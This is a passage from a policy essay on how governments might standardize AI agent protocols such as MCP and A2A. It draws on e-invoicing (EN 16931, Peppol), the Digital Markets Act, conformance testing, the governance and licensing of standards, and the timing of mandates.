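In both formats, the label on 14.25 refers to BT-146, which the standard defines as the net price, so a converter between the two can treat it as the price after any discount. A gross price has its own number, BT-148. The unit is compulsory too, so a seller that bills by the box has to say so. The City Garages order in the earlier examples left out these details.

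The list is short because public bodies have to accept both formats on it, and each additional format would mean more work for every public body in Europe. The committee also published a mapping to EDIFACT, but the directive does not require public bodies to accept EDIFACT invoices.

The standard still leaves some local differences, because countries and industries may publish narrower versions of it, much like EDI's implementation guides. Germany's version, XRechnung, requires a buyer's reference that public offices use to route the invoice, so an invoice without one can comply with the European standard but fail the German rules. But the seller only has to add one known field, which is much easier than supporting another format.

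Peppol, which began in 2008 as an EU-funded project, deals with delivery. The parts maker sends its invoice to a service provider, which looks up the customer's address and which documents the customer can receive, then passes the invoice to the customer's provider. Peppol's providers resemble the old value-added networks, except that they all agree to common rules and must exchange documents with one another. Peppol made UBL the invoice format that everyone on its network must support. Its members evidently found one common format cheaper than two, even with agreed meanings.

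The EU is now extending this approach from public buyers to trade between companies. In March 2025, governments adopted a VAT reform called VAT in the Digital Age (ViDA), which will require electronic invoices based on EN 16931 for most sales between companies in different member states from July 2030. Countries that already had their own systems for reporting domestic sales have until 2035 to align them. Italy, for example, had required electronic invoices between domestic companies since 2019, so even a rule about what invoice data means had to accommodate systems already in use.

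Invoices are also an easy case. European tax law already specified what an invoice must contain, which gave EN 16931 much of its list before work on the standard began. No law lists what a purchase order for brake pads must contain, and orders vary more between industries than invoices do.

Still, this approach suits agents better than HIPAA's. If AI models can convert labels cheaply, a government gains little by choosing between "qty" and "quantity". It could instead support a public list of terms and ask that agents link their fields to it. City Garages could then keep its own "price" label in an A2A message, as long as the message identified it as BT-146. A model writing a converter could work from an official definition, and an investigator could check the result against the same definition. NIST's work on agents has so far concentrated on security and identity, and the agency would need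 industries' help to write such lists. It could start with its listening sessions on obstacles in particular sectors.

### Duties on dominant companies

A common format does not help a company that cannot get permission to connect. When IBM stopped working on links between its British EDI network and its rivals' networks, a law could have required it to continue. The main American networks later connected to one another, apparently without any such law, perhaps because their customers insisted.

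The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties of this kind on large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Meta, for example, has to let other messaging services exchange messages with WhatsApp if they ask. The duty applied first to messages between two people and extends later to group chats and calls. Meta published its terms in March 2024, and the first two outside services, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected in November 2025.

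The WhatsApp case also shows that such duties can open networks to competitors without giving those networks a common standard. Meta designed the interface, and smaller services have to adapt to it, just as Ford's suppliers had to use Ford's part numbers. If three gatekeepers each published their own interface, a small competitor would need three connections.

Two European Commission cases concern AI assistants' access to other companies' platforms. In December 2025, the Commission opened an ordinary competition case over Meta's terms for AI companies that want to offer assistants through WhatsApp. In January 2026, it opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act to specify how Google must let competing AI services use the Android features available to its own assistant, Gemini. Access matters because an agent could support MCP and A2A perfectly and still be useless on a phone that does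 not let it work with other apps.

A similar duty to admit merchants on fair terms could help in shopping, where the company that runs the Agentic Commerce Protocol's programme could turn City Garages down. It would help only if a law imposed it on that company. The Digital Markets Act covers virtual assistants in principle, but its duties apply to a particular service only once the Commission designates it.

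Every outside connection also gives attackers another way in, and a tricked agent can do more damage than a chat message. The Act allows gatekeepers to take necessary and proportionate precautions. Regulators then have to judge whether a company is protecting its users, keeping out a competitor, or both.

### Shared profiles and tests

Standards bodies can do a good deal without new laws. A profile, or implementation guide, reduces the number of choices in a standard. A test shows whether software follows it. FIPS 161-2 provided for shared profiles, but a profile helps only if companies implement it correctly. Even a simple automatic check would have found the conflicting codes for pieces in Adient's guide.

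EN 16931 comes with checks that software can run before a person sees an invoice. One checks that the line amounts add up to the stated sum. If City Garages buys 200 brake pads at 14.25 and 60 oil filters at 6.75, the lines come to 2,850 and 405, and software can reject the invoice if it gives any sum other than 3,255. But an invoice can pass these checks and still list something the customer didn't order. If City Garages had ordered 200 single brake pads, an invoice for 200 boxes at 57.00 a box would pass.

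The two main ways to test a protocol are conformance tests, which run each program against the specification or a reference program, and interoperability tests, which run two companies' programs against each other. With 20 clients and 50 servers, testing every client with every server would take 1,000 tests, compared with 70 conformance tests. Some interoperability testing can still be worthwhile, because two programs can both pass a conformance test and disagree about something the specification left open. A2A's "returnImmediately" setting, which different documents describe differently, could cause such a disagreement.

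In August 2026, the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, organized interoperability tests for MCP. In its *Call for participation*, the foundation asked each company to test at least one role, such as client, server or login system, against another company's software. Each company kept a table of what it had tested and with how many partners. A result counted only if both companies agreed on it, and the foundation planned to publish the combined results.

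One of the features offered was the replacement for MCP's flawed method of registering applications. Companies may keep the old method partly because they do not know whether the new one works with everyone else's software. Published results can show them whether it does, and can show buyers which suppliers have not switched.

A2A would benefit from similar tests, since many published Agent Cards do not follow the specification. The A2A project could offer a free checker, and directory operators could refuse to list a card that fails. Checking a card would take little work, because it is a short public file and can be read without connecting to the agent behind it.

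Bucknall and colleagues make similar suggestions for security. MCP's software kits could warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server, as browsers came to warn about unencrypted websites. Large companies and government agencies could also require verified servers for important work. In the early days of the web, the card industry similarly required encryption for payments, long before most other sites used it. But none of these measures can work until the specification defines a verified server.

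Mandatory profiles can also divide users, as A2A's extensions might. The bodies that write profiles can reduce this risk by using the same basic terms, such as price and quantity. At the lower levels, standards bodies' work does not yet seem to overlap much. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) compares the AI work of the main web and internet standards bodies and finds less direct duplication than one might expect. But it also names six other organizations working on AI standards, along with various industry groups.

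### Who controls a standard and who pays for it

Rules about voting and copyright matter more once a government requires people to use a standard. X12 holds the copyright in all its standards and guides, and sells several kinds of licence. MCP and A2A have open-source licences, so anyone can use, copy and change the protocols for free.

| What a company wants to do | X12 | MCP and A2A |
|---|---|---|
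| Read the full specification | Paid subscription or licence; a free account shows only part | Free |
| Develop and test software | Developer licence | Free |
| Use it in its own systems | Internal licence | Free |
| Put it in a product for customers | Commercial licence | Free |
| Publish a changed version | X12's permission | Allowed |

HIPAA requires American hospitals to use a standard that belongs to a private organization, and software makers need a licence to build it into their products. A government has much more power to negotiate the licence terms before it mandates a standard than afterwards. European standards also normally cost money, but the EU arranged for the core of EN 16931 to be free. The United Nations also publishes EDIFACT's directories for free.

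Somebody still has to pay the people who maintain a standard. Licence fees and membership dues are one answer to the free-rider problem that White and colleagues describe. MCP relies on large companies instead. According to Bucknall and colleagues, everyone in its leadership works for one of the eight companies in the Agentic AI Foundation's top tier. Developers can use the protocol for free, but those companies have most of the say in how it changes. Public funders such as the National Science Foundation could pay for some of the work without getting a vote.

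An open licence offers some protection, but less than it appears to. If MCP's leaders made a change that favoured their employers, other developers could copy the protocol and continue without them, which X12's users could not lawfully do. But Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a rival version would get far, because the companies that might support it already back MCP.

Some other open-source projects have more accountable leaders. The contributors to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in data centres, elect its steering committee for two-year terms. At PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, a large majority of the core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer. MCP could adopt either rule without changing its specification, if its two lead maintainers agreed to propose it.

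Open rules do not guarantee broad participation. Anyone can join the Internet Engineering Task Force, but between 2010 and 2019 the most active tenth of its contributors wrote 32 to 42 percent of the draft standards. Many contributors work for large technology companies, which can afford to pay people to attend. X12 bases its dues on a member's size and type, which makes it easier for small organizations to join, but a doctor's office still has nobody to send to the meetings. Reserving a seat for users like these, or paying someone to represent them, may help them more than open membership does.

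Bucknall and colleagues advise policymakers to judge a project by how it works in practice, not by whether it calls itself open or neutral. A government that plans to rely on MCP could also ask for changes first, such as a board for organizations that use the protocol but do not sell AI. The foundation has a reason to agree, since public contracts would bring its members more business.

### When to act

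A government may choose a bad standard if it chooses early, but if it waits, everybody may have already built something else. Four earlier mandates offer some guidance, although they are too few to prove much.

| Requirement | What existed at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OSI networking for US agencies, 1990 | Few working products, while TCP/IP was spreading | The government relaxed the rule in 1995 |
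| X12 for US health claims, 2002–2003 | Working X12 messages and about 400 formats | A common family of formats, with slow updates |
| HTTPS for US federal websites, 2016 | A standard from 2000 and newly free certificates | Helped to make encryption normal |
| EN 16931 for public buyers in the EU, 2019 | UBL and several national formats | A common core with national additions |

OSI is the clearest failure, and the only one of the four cases in which the government required a standard before there was software that worked well. The US government imposed OSI through the same kind of federal standard as FIPS 161. In the other three cases, users already had working technology, and the government mainly gave them a reason to adopt it at about the same time.

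Agent protocols are still changing too fast for governments to mandate their technical details. A law passed in spring 2026 requiring the then-current version of MCP would have made the opening handshake compulsory a few months before the maintainers removed it. Companies would have had to choose between the law and the new design, or support both. Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments which insist on the slower, traditional process for setting standards may find that industry has moved on without them.

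Sometimes governments have no standard to mandate yet. Kang and Diponegoro found that none of the five protocols they examined defines when an agent must pass a decision to a person. A government can already require companies to keep people in charge of important decisions, as the EU's AI Act does for some systems, but it cannot yet point to a standard way for agents to hand those decisions over. In June, Kang and Diponegoro estimated that extensions could narrow such gaps within six to twelve months. A government could use that time to fund and test competing designs.

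Waiting is riskier for matters that get harder to change as more people use a protocol. Security checks are harder to add later because server authors resist any that would break their existing software. Voting rights and licence terms are also harder to change later, because the people who hold power under the current rules have to agree to give it up. Shared terms for orders and prices get harder to introduce each time another industry writes its own. The two advertising protocols could still merge without disrupting many users, because neither runs at scale yet.

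A mandate can also specify how it will be updated. HIPAA names a version of X12, so moving to the next one takes a new regulation. A rule for agents could instead require support for the current version of a protocol, and for the previous one during a fixed transition period. MCP already keeps most features for at least twelve months after marking them for removal, which could serve as that period. But whoever controls the protocol could then change what the law requires, so a government would need to settle the protocol's voting rules before writing such a clause.
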